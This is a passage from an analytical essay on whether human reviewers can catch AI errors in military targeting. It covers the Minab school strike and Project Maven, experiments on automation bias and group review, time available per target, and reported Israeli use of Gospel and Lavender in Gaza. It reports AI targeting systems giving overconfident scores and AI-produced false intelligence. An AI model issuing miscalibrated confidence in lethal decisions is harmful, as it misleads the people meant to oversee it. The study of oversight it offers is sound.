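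The warnings were less specific than some of the coverage implies. An entry can be ten years old and still be correct, and if many entries carried the same warning, it did not distinguish the school from an actual barracks. The commanders apparently knew that an unknown share of their targets might be wrong, but the analyst's note that would have identified this one was in another system. This helps explain how they overlooked the school, but it is a poor excuse for attacking the whole group of targets without rechecking them, because the warnings were meant to prompt that check.

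### Whether anyone vetted the target

The Joint Chiefs' doctrine makes vetting the rule for planned attacks, but The Decoder, summarising Manson's June report as it appeared in the Los Angeles Times, calls it optional. The Decoder also reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but that it is unclear whether the review included vetting. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign.

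Validation alone would probably not have exposed the error. Staff who believed the building belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval base could have concluded, without making any further mistake, that attacking it was useful and lawful. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a target after the analyst raised concerns. If staff kept validating the site without vetting it again, they were repeatedly applying sound rules to a false description of the building.

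*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, Semafor, 2026) cites people familiar with American practice who said that human reviewers would also have looked over planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. Anyone who noticed something odd could have asked for computer-vision software to compare old and new images for changes. But a reviewer who saw only the existing file would have had little reason to doubt it, and therefore little reason to request the comparison.

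Senator Kaine asked the Pentagon what formal procedures let analysts report doubts about a target, and what happens to the target afterwards. These are probably better questions than whether vetting took place, because a second group of analysts working only from MIDB and seven-year-old images could have vetted the school and approved it as a target. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes how American forces improved their targeting in earlier years, partly by relying on several intelligence sources and on teams that advised on the civilian environment. Such a team could have known about the school even if no one in the DIA had recorded it.

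### What staff expected Maven to catch

Bloomberg published a longer investigation in September, based on accounts from officials involved in the unreleased inquiry. Erfan's (2026) *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* summarizes the investigation in detail, in a newsletter that openly campaigns against the Trump administration. The title overstates the findings, because the Pentagon declined to comment and the summary lists outdated intelligence and cuts to civilian-harm staff alongside overreliance on AI.

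According to Erfan, staff at Central Command used Maven to cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some of them reportedly expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Nobody has said publicly how many people expected this, or whether the expectation came from their training or from the software itself.

Software can display two sources without comparing them, and Maven could not have compared the target entry with the 2019 note unless it had access to the tool that held the note. Whether it had that access is not public. Still, a user could easily assume that Maven would flag a contradiction, because it combined well over a hundred sources of data on one map.

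Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If Palantir is right about its responsibilities, the DIA and Central Command were responsible for finding old data. Some of Central Command's staff thought that Maven was doing it, and a misunderstanding like this can leave a check undone without anyone deciding to drop it.

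After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". This shows that such a check was technically possible within months, which makes it harder to argue that nobody could have expected one. Erfan treats the change as an admission in practice, which goes a little too far, since a company can improve a product after an accident the product did not cause.

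This account is in some tension with CNN's. If the target-development software already warned users that the Iranian data was old, it is strange that staff were waiting for Maven to do so. Perhaps MIDB and MARS displayed warnings that did not carry over into Maven, or senior commanders saw the warnings but the people assembling the lists did not. In either case, the people looking at the target may not have seen the warning.

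### Whether people or AI failed

Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who collect intelligence and build target lists over many years. The base was a fixed site that the military had probably listed long before the war, whereas AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. The sources also thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than a human team, and even an internet search would have turned up the school. *27 Years Later* agrees that an old database entry is the most likely cause, but says AI may have made the rush to so many targets possible. On 26 November, O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that former officials thought AI systems in the war had largely done what they were programmed to do, while people may have been unable to keep up.

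The other reading is that reliance on AI contributed. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify its top-priority targets in Iran. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site. Together with the staff's expectation that Maven would flag bad data, these reports suggest that the software helped select the target and gave people a reason not to check it.

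The first reading convincingly explains where the error came from. The building was no longer part of the base by 2016, so the military label probably predated Project Maven, which began in 2017. The school could have been on the list without an algorithm misreading an image. But Albergotti was writing in March, before most of the reporting on how staff used Maven, and the origin of the error does not explain why nobody caught it. The second reading is about that failure, so both could be correct.

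How much Maven contributed depends on what would have happened without it. Staff drawing up the list by hand from MIDB would have found the same false entry. They might still have attacked the school, but they might also have examined it for longer or not reached such a low-priority building on the first day. "Recommended" is also ambiguous, since the software could have picked the site out of thousands or retrieved a target that people had already validated. Maven's records could probably settle much of this if they show when it proposed the site, what date it displayed for the intelligence, and whether anyone opened the underlying file.

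David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had probably made the final decision. This is very likely true, given American policy. It supports premise 1, about formal authority, but not premise 2, because a commander who had only the old description could decide freely and carefully to attack a naval building and still destroy a school.

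### Software as a source of outside information

AI could also make premise 2 easier to satisfy. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to automatically compare every target with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. This would probably have worked in Minab, where Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, as Albergotti notes. A program could check thousands of entries this way overnight, and could compare old and recent satellite images without waiting for a reviewer to become suspicious.

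Public information can be wrong, and an enemy could list a headquarters as a school, so a conflict with the target's file should prompt another look but not decide the matter. The software's value also depends on where its information comes from. If Palantir's new functions only check material already in a target's file, they might flag that the newest image is seven years old, but they could not detect a playground missing from the file. If CNN's sources are right, the military already had warnings about the age of its data and bypassed them, so another alert would help only if a commander had to resolve it before the attack.

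AI can also create evidence that only appears independent. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes a false report, produced with the help of AI, that circulated across the American military in the spring, during the war. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response. Officers who received the report could easily have taken it for separate intelligence from a human analyst. A reviewer who compares an AI recommendation with a written report therefore needs to know who or what wrote the report, and from which sources.

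The most obvious remedy for Minab is to connect the databases, so that an analyst's note about a school reaches everyone who might order an attack on it. That would have given the reviewers the right information. But more of them would also rely on one shared record, and a false entry would reach them all just as quickly. A connected system would still need some people to examine the place itself, through new images or local sources, before they read its database entry.

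## Whether a group corrects a machine's mistake

Premise 3 is that the people who review an AI system's output are disposed to disagree with it when it is wrong. Even a reviewer with a recent image of a school has to trust the image over the software's label to catch a mistake. The main threat to this premise is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. An officer who approves a strike on a tractor because software labelled it a launcher makes what psychologists call an error of commission. In an error of omission, people miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. This may have happened at Central Command, where some staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence about Minab.

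People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than their own judgement, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

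### How West Point cadets compared with the public

Kahn and colleagues also ran what they call the first direct experiment on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, completed a short online task. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were all 25 or younger, had some university education, and had done the same task in 2022.

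Each person had a few seconds to check an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail against a guide and decide whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They then usually received a recommendation, which the researchers said came from either an AI or a human analyst on their team, and could keep or change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages cover all trials with AI advice, about half of which was right. When the advice was wrong, the researchers estimate from a statistical model that the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

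Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public did so in 45.1%. However, they count anyone who did not change their answer as having rejected the advice. The number of trials suggests that this includes many people whose first answer was already right. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about automation bias than about algorithm aversion.

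The cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the aircraft in practice rounds. The public identified 52%, barely better than guessing. The gap in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference and for people's trust in AI and experience with it. None of those factors had a clear effect of its own, so it is hard to attribute the gap to West Point's teaching about AI. The gap could also reflect the academy's selection of students, its military training, or the timing, since the cadets did the task three years after the public, when AI chatbots had become common.

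### Advice that people cannot check

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference. Their participants watched eight images of places flash past in about five seconds, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They answered again and decided whether to fire a missile, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

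When a robot disagreed with them, people reversed 58.3% of their identifications in a laboratory experiment with 135 participants and 67.3% in an online one with 423. In those cases, their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online, which is worse than chance. The robot had told them it could make mistakes. Its human appearance mattered little, since people still reversed 65% of their answers when a plain machine disagreed by text.

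The two experiments' results probably differ so much because the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fleeting memory. Holbrook's participants were on average about 55% confident in their first answers, and those who kept their answers when the robot disagreed had been more confident than those who changed them. They were also less willing to reverse an identification when they had first seen civilians, so the possibility of killing someone made them more careful.

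Holbrook and colleagues did not intend their task to resemble real targeting. A strike cell can replay its video, for example. But its members cannot look up what a driver intends to do next, and they may be about as unsure on such questions as these participants were.

### Why people defer and why they refuse

One cause of automation bias is limited attention. Skitka tested this in *Automation*, a report for NASA, with 80 students in a simple flight simulation. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced when something needed a response, but it did not announce six of these events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six, while those without it missed about 0.2.

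The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.9 of them on average, though they knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges on the same screen were always right. Yet students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. A headquarters could likewise get better results after adding AI while its staff made mistakes they would not have made without it.

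People also trust a system more when it has been right before. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more of these errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Skitka's aid was about 94% reliable, while about half of the advice to the cadets was wrong, so the cadets had far more chances to notice mistakes. Reviewers of a system accurate enough for use in war would have few such chances.

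Displayed confidence can make a wrong answer more persuasive. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% versus 4.6%), and whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible if the description is true. A system's confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right.

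In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental targeting AI that greatly overestimated its own accuracy. Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* that the program worked well on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an angle. With data from a different sensor, it was right only about 25% of the time, but its confidence score was still 90%. "It was confidently wrong," Simpson said, a remark Military Times also quotes. A reviewer who trusted the score would have expected about 10 mistakes in every 100 detections, when there were about 75. This was one experimental program five years ago, so it doesn't show how accurate Maven is today.

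More recent systems have also given unreliable confidence scores. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran a quiz tournament in which nine teams of experienced players worked with AI systems, mostly built on models from 2024 and 2025. When teams revised an answer because of the AIs' confidence scores, they were right only 52% of the time.

The order and wording of information on a screen may matter too. A reviewer who sees the machine's recommendation first can easily end up looking for reasons to agree with it, and the top item in a ranking probably has a similar advantage. In a target-labelling task in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, people distrusted the software most when it reported what it "thinks" a target is. The researchers suggest people may have more readily accepted a message saying the software had "marked" the target.

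A more detailed interface does not necessarily help people catch an AI's mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people using the simplest of four interfaces overrode 44% of the AI's wrong advice, while those using the richest overrode 35%. The second group also accepted more of the AI's correct advice (77% against 68%), so the richer interface made people more trusting of the AI whether it was right or wrong.

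Algorithm aversion often comes from people's confidence in their own first answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 judgements from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting fake videos. People adopted correct advice that contradicted their own judgement only 34% of the time. Visible failures can also make people reject a system, as when the troops in Somalia disconnected an early version of Maven. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes a fighter pilot in a military test several years ago who switched off an AI assistant before it could help.

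### Whether a second person helps

Skitka and colleagues tested whether adding a second person would help. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) reports that pairs and people working alone were equally likely to miss events and to follow wrong instructions. The study used the same flight simulation as before, with 48 pairs of students and 48 students working alone. In each pair, one student acted as pilot and handled the controls. The other shared the monitoring but also had to do multiplication problems, much as a specialist in a strike cell has other work besides checking the software.

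One explanation is social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share the task. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who shared the job of watching an automated system cross-checked it less than people who worked alone, and each found 25% fewer of its failures. Even when teammates' results were combined, the teams did no better than one person.

Adding a second person can fail to catch more errors if both people check less carefully than they would alone, even when they have independent information. Suppose one person working alone would catch 90 of 100 errors, but each person in a pair relaxes and catches a quarter fewer, or 67.5. If their checks are otherwise independent, both miss 0.325 × 0.325 of the errors, or about 11 in 100. Together they catch about 89, slightly fewer than one person working alone.

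Groups can also defer to AI more than individuals do. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared 92 groups of two or three people with 93 individuals. Participants received advice from COMPAS, a program that several American states have used, and predicted whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. Group members discussed each case in a chatroom and had to agree on an answer.

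| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Predicted correctly overall | 55% | 58% |

The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. The groups followed wrong advice nearly as often as right advice, as one would expect if the software were largely making the decision. But each defendant's profile gave them only eight facts to check the advice against, and the task is hard for anyone. A targeting board with several sources of intelligence should be able to do better.

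The chat records suggest that the AI gained influence because many discussions began with its prediction, which gave everyone the same starting point, and because participants used it to settle disagreements. One wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." If two analysts on a board disagree about whether a building is a headquarters, that should be a reason to look for more evidence. Using the software as a tiebreaker would let the board approve the target while they still disagree.

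### Expertise, rank and the duty to object

A targeting board has some advantages over these groups. Its members know different things, and some have a duty to raise doubts. The quiz tournament suggests that expertise can help. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, while always picking the better of the two AI answers they saw would have scored 77.6%.

Different opinions may be less useful than separate evidence. Chiang and colleagues found that groups whose members tended to judge defendants differently relied less on the AI but were no more accurate. Unlike the specialists who vet a target, these group members had no separate evidence to contribute.

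A duty to object probably works best when people feel responsible for a particular check. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied professional pilots in simulated flights and found that those who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect, so careful people may simply feel more accountable. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who expected feedback on their own performance worked about as hard as those working alone, and the advantage of having a team returned.

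Boards could use this by giving each member a separate check and later telling them whether they were right. In war, boards often cannot give that feedback, because a force may never learn of its errors, or may show the findings to only a few officers, as apparently happened after Minab.

Rank can keep people from voicing doubts. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) cites research that links groupthink, in which the wish to agree overrides doubts, to hierarchies that inhibit dissent. Chiang's participants were anonymous equals. On a board, a lieutenant who questions a recommendation may have to contradict a colonel as well as the software. These experiments could therefore underestimate how much a real board defers.

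Rank can also help if the senior officer uses it to draw out doubts. Johnson's *Human Error and Group Work* describes a study of air crews, which found that captains whose crews made fewer errors stated more of their plans aloud and asked for more information. The chair of a board could similarly ask each specialist for an opinion before giving their own.

A group can also appoint someone to argue against the prevailing view, as the inspector general proposed after the Kabul strike. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people in this role can struggle to argue for what they do not believe, which makes their objections superficial. The paper also notes that an AI system in this role improved groups' decisions "under the right conditions". For targeting, such a system would also need information that the recommending system lacked.

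### From students to targeting boards

None of these experiments studied a working targeting board, and it is hard to know which way this skews the results. Board members have years of experience, know what harm a mistake could do, and can ask for more intelligence, which should make them better than students at catching errors. But experiments are short and contain many mistakes, while an officer on a night shift may see hundreds of correct recommendations before a wrong one.

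Robohub's *do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* reports a similar concern from researchers who study factory inspection. They expect people to lose more motivation over long, routine shifts with little feedback. They also point out that social loafing is hard to reproduce in a lab because participants know that someone is watching.

Research on pilots provides some evidence that professional experience alone does not prevent automation bias. Skitka reports that the bias persisted in two-person crews of trained pilots, although that study had no solo pilots for comparison. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots sometimes "remembered" seeing evidence that had not been there. If targeting staff do the same, an investigator who asks them what they checked before a strike could get an honest but false answer.

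Cadets are closer to future officers than most students are, but they are a limited substitute for a board. They worked alone, had no commander to contradict, and could not make errors of omission because of the experiment's design. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with sergeants and with mid-career and senior officers, who are more like the people on boards and in strike cells.

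### What training changes

Kahn and colleagues take their results as initial evidence that training and experience can reduce automation bias. Skitka's experiment with crews tested this more directly by assigning students to different kinds of training. Students who received ordinary instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong directives. Those who learned about automation bias and how to avoid it followed 2.59, about a third fewer. Neither telling students that they must verify every directive nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one had a clear effect.

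This is encouraging, because teaching board members about the bias would be inexpensive. But even the students with the best training followed about 43% of the wrong directives. The training also had no effect on errors of omission, which may be more relevant to Minab. Someone who learns to question Maven's recommendations may still not notice that it failed to give a warning. To catch that, staff would have to check for old data themselves, whether or not the software flagged it.

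Training also works better if people can judge what a sensible answer looks like. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official named Cropsey argues for narrow uses of AI because operators then have "a fairly good intuition" about the results. An analyst knows roughly how far an aircraft can fly on a tank of fuel, but has no such intuition about whether a score of 83 means someone is a fighter.

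### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Reviewers can also form their own judgement before they see the recommendation. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets that support this practice. When people had judged a case correctly and then received wrong advice, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. The same reluctance to change their answers also made them ignore good advice.

Gor and colleagues also had each quiz team agree on an answer before seeing the answers of two AI systems. Teams gave up a right answer for a wrong one only 1.7% of the time, though this rose to over 10% when both AIs agreed on the wrong answer. That could matter for Maven, which now uses models from several companies, because those models may sometimes make the same mistake.

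| Study | Who took part | Answered before seeing the advice? | How often they followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets; the public | Yes | About 8%; about 18% |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Volunteers in two experiments | Yes | 58% and 67%, counting all random disagreement |
| Chiang and colleagues | Individuals; groups | No | 53%; 68% |
| Berger and colleagues | People in ten datasets | Yes | 20% of those who had been right |
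| Gor and colleagues | Expert quiz teams | Yes | 1.7% of those who had been right |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the tasks differed and some of Chiang's participants would have made the same mistake without the AI. But Holbrook's results are a warning that judging first is not enough if people have little basis for their judgement. The quiz teams had no answer, or little confidence in one, about half of the time, and in 96% of those cases they adopted an AI's answer. An officer who has never seen the target folder is in a similar position.

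Berger and colleagues go further and propose that the human should not see the AI's answer. A person and an AI each judge the case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer. In simulations with the ten datasets, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average than giving people AI advice. The AI was right in 77% of cases, and the method made much better use of its correct answers.

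When the AI was wrong, however, the method was about 12 points less accurate than giving people advice. People tended to get the same cases wrong as the AI, so the second person rejected its wrong answer only 47% of the time. Overall accuracy is a poor measure for targeting because attacking a school is far worse than waiting another day to attack a barracks. A force could keep the separate judgements but change the rule so that any disagreement stops the attack until someone finds new evidence.

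This would be difficult with software that also nominates the targets. An analyst who receives an image because Maven flagged it already knows what the software found. The force could hide this by mixing flagged images with images the software had passed over and asking the analyst to label them all. The force would also need enough staff to handle the disagreements, which arose in about a third of the cases Berger and colleagues studied. At that rate, a headquarters with 300 nominations a day would have to re-examine about 100 of them.

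## How many targets people can review in the time they have

Premise 4 is that reviewers of an AI system's output have time to check it and disagree. A headquarters that has to re-examine 100 disputed targets a day therefore needs enough hours to do it. A board that reviewed 1,000 targets in 24 hours, one after another and without a break, would have about 86 seconds for each.

A board could confirm in 86 seconds that the suspected command post in the earlier example has a complete target folder, but it would have almost no time to discuss whether half of the vehicles outside are ambulances. Ten panels working in parallel would each have about 14 minutes per target. A lawyer could read a short folder in that time and ask how many patients sleep in the clinic next door, but there would probably not be enough time for anyone to find the answer.

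Ten panels would also need 180 people, with six members each and three shifts a day. And they help only if each panel's chair can approve an attack. Approval usually comes from a three-star commander, according to a former senior defence official in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. One general considering every target separately would still have 86 seconds for each, however many panels had reviewed it first. Generals can avoid this limit by delegating approval or approving a whole list at once.

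Reviewers have to look at more targets than are attacked, because they also review the ones they refuse. A board that refused a third of its nominations would have to review 1,500 to approve 1,000, which would leave 58 seconds for each.

Boards can leave more time for difficult targets by reviewing simple ones quickly. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 are isolated radars and similar objects that take 30 seconds each. The board would finish those in seven and a half hours and have nearly ten minutes for each of the other 100. But this works only if someone can tell which targets are difficult. The school in Minab would probably have looked simple because its record described a military building.

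### Time spent before the attack

These figures are for the extreme case in which all the review takes place on the day of the attack. Review of planned air attacks normally starts earlier. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that American forces need 72 hours to plan and coordinate a day's aircraft and crews. Analysts, lawyers and planners work on several days' targets at once, so a headquarters can attack 1,000 targets a day even though each target spends three days with them.

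People may have much longer to review targets for the start of a war. The United States had been developing targets for a possible war with Iran for decades, the former official told The Washington Post. The Israeli military has said that Israel and the United States spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites and building target lists before this war. If that meant 10,000 hours for 13,000 targets, each would have had about 46 minutes. Those hours included finding the sites, so the time for checking them was shorter.

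Target reviews done early become less reliable as the facts change. Three people familiar with American vetting told the newspaper that older targets may not have received updated vetting, given the speed and scale of the campaign. But the United States and Israel chose when to begin the war, so their leaders had some control over how much rechecking happened first.

### The pace of strikes on Iran

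The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS, which says this was ten times what was possible before Maven. That implies an earlier limit of about 100 a day, but CSIS gives no source for it. The Washington Post reported that Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, the twelfth day. An Israeli military official told the newspaper that Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets. Klare writes that on 8 April the White House put the American total for the first 38 days at more than 13,000.

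The table shows how long a single board would have had for each target if it had reviewed them all as they were attacked, assuming each total was spread evenly over its period.

| Source | What the figure counts | Targets a day | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | US targets, first 24 hours | Over 1,000 | Under 86 seconds |
| The Washington Post | US targets, first 12 days | About 460 | About 3 minutes |
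| Klare, from the White House | US targets, first 38 days | About 340 | About 4 minutes |
| The Washington Post, from an Israeli official | Israeli targets, about the first 12 days | About 280 | About 5 minutes |

The Israeli figures average nearly two strikes per target, so strikes and targets need separate counts. None of these sources explains whether a compound with several aiming points counts as one target or several.

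The American pace fell to about 290 targets a day after 11 March, but reviewers did not necessarily have more time for each one. As a force works through its prepared list, more of its targets are likely to be new ones that nobody studied before the war.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a related data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Stanley (2026) also says in *Written Statement for the Record* that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East fell from weeks to hours. The two statements could both be true if they describe different steps. Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds, and that humans always make the final decisions. Neither official said how long a person now spends looking at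 a target before approving it, and premise 4 depends on that number.

### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The best-known measure of Maven's efficiency comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which soldiers find, approve and fire at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven during the series. With Maven, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the American cell of more than 2,000 staff that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date this result to 2022, whereas CSIS places it in the 2023 and 2024 exercises.

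The comparison is about how many people it takes to process targets, and Probasco does not report how many wrong targets either cell approved. An exercise also leaves out much of what makes real targets hard to review, such as displaced families who have moved into a clinic without anyone recording it.

The effect of having 1,980 fewer people depends on what they were doing. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said in March 2026 that before such software people spent 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it, according to CSIS. If that split applied to the 2003 cell, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts. Software that gathered all the data could then have replaced most of the staff without reducing the analysis. But the exercise cell had only 20 people, so either the software also took over some of the analysis, or each target got about a third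 as much of it. Cukor's percentages are a rough recollection, so the calculation can't show which happened, but it suggests that people did less analysis as well as less data gathering.

According to Probasco, Army leaders hope to use Maven to reach 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour, counting both the targets that soldiers choose and those they dismiss. At that rate, a cell of 20 people could give each decision 72 seconds of one person's time. If an analyst, a lawyer and an officer all had to look at each target, they would have 24 seconds apiece.

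Wikipedia's *Project Maven* relays a more modest estimate of the change from a senior targeting officer, who thought it possible to decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. The time for each target would fall from two minutes to 45 seconds. Better information could make the faster decisions just as accurate, but the estimate doesn't show whether it would, because it counts all decisions rather than correct ones.

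### Gospel's list of buildings

The most detailed public claims about hurried review concern Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023. In 2021, a book by "Brigadier General Y.S." had already proposed a machine that would generate thousands of targets in wartime and remove a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving them. The journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) identified the writer as the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, in *'Lavender'*, part of an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call.

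Israel's military uses several systems for different jobs. Gospel, called Habsora in Hebrew, identifies buildings and other structures that militants may be using. According to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, a November 2023 report by +972 described Gospel as generating targets "almost automatically".

*Mass assassination factory*, a partisan article from In Defence of Marxism, repeats the report's best-known figures, which come from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military. Describing the 2021 war, he said that analysts had sometimes produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine produced 100 in one day. That is about 730 times the earlier daily rate, but it exaggerates the software's contribution because it compares a day of war, when many more people work on targets, with a year that included long quiet periods.

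At 100 targets a day, one board would have about 14 minutes for each, the same as the ten panels had in the first calculation, so Gospel's speed alone did not force anyone to approve a building in seconds. But *Everything is intentional*, by the campaign group BDS Movement, quotes an officer from the same report who said that a person checks the targets before each attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them".

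### Lavender's list of names

Abraham reported in April 2024 that Lavender, the system that produces names, gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It compared them with known members, using signs such as how often someone changed phones. A third system, Where's Daddy?, tracked the people Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they entered their homes, where their families often were.

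Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to identify targets in the war. All six said that Lavender had played a central role, and four said it had at one stage listed as many as 37,000 men, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report reveals that Israel used AI to identify thousands of targets*. The total rose and fell as officers changed the score at which someone counted as a militant. The figure is a count of suspects, not of people Israel attacked.

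In the early weeks of the war, the army reportedly gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking why the system had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, doing "dozens of them every day", and adding no value beyond being "a stamp of approval". Another, quoted by Common Dreams, said that a person had to verify a target "for just a few seconds". At first the officers checked for the machine's mistakes, but later they confirmed only that the target was a man.

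The 20 seconds are one officer's estimate of their own practice with suspected junior militants, not an average for the army. Even so, the officer's account suggests that a shortage of time was not the whole problem. Reviewing 60 names at 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes, while an eight-hour shift would have allowed eight minutes for each name. The officer presumably had other work, but the lack of any duty to look further probably mattered at least as much as the shortage of time.

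At 20 seconds a name, one person could review the whole list of 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. Spending 20 minutes on each name would take 50 people about 31 such days. A team of that size is large but possible for a national army, so the brief checks also reflected a choice about how many people to assign.

Abraham's sources said that the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists after staff checked several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were right. If that rate held for the full list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men were wrongly marked. The error rate may have been higher, because lowering the score for inclusion adds people about whom the evidence is weaker. The reported mistakes included police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who had the same name as a militant or a phone that once belonged to one. Confirming that the target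 was a man would catch a phone that had changed hands only if its new user was a woman.

The sources also said that in the first weeks officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior militant, and that on several occasions the army authorised more than 100 for a senior commander. A fixed allowance saves time because officers can compare the estimated deaths with a set limit instead of judging each attack separately. According to Abraham, software estimated how many civilians were in many of the homes, often without anyone watching the building. Hours could pass between an alert from Where's Daddy? and the bombing, and some attacks killed a family after the target had left.

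### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military denies much of this. In a reply quoted in IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, it said it does not use an AI system "that identifies terrorist operatives". It described its systems as tools that help analysts gather and analyse intelligence, and Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army may attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the definitions in international law and any stricter Israeli rules. It also said it requires an assessment of the expected advantage and civilian harm for each strike, and denied approving strikes by category.

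The two sides disagree about whether the software scored people as likely militants, and only one can be right. Their accounts of human review may describe different things, since the military set out what its directives require and the officers described what they did on shift. Analysts could have been required to examine each name independently and still have spent only 20 seconds on it. The military gave no review times or number of refused names in its reply, though these would have answered the officers most directly.

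Some later reporting supports what the officers said about casualties. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order from the first day of the Gaza war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack but maintained that its conduct was lawful. Much less has emerged about review times. In May, an essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, still relied on media reports to describe Gospel and Lavender. Five people told The Washington Post in March that both the Israeli and the American militaries were using Maven in the Iran war, so the Gaza testimony may not describe how Israel now approves its targets.

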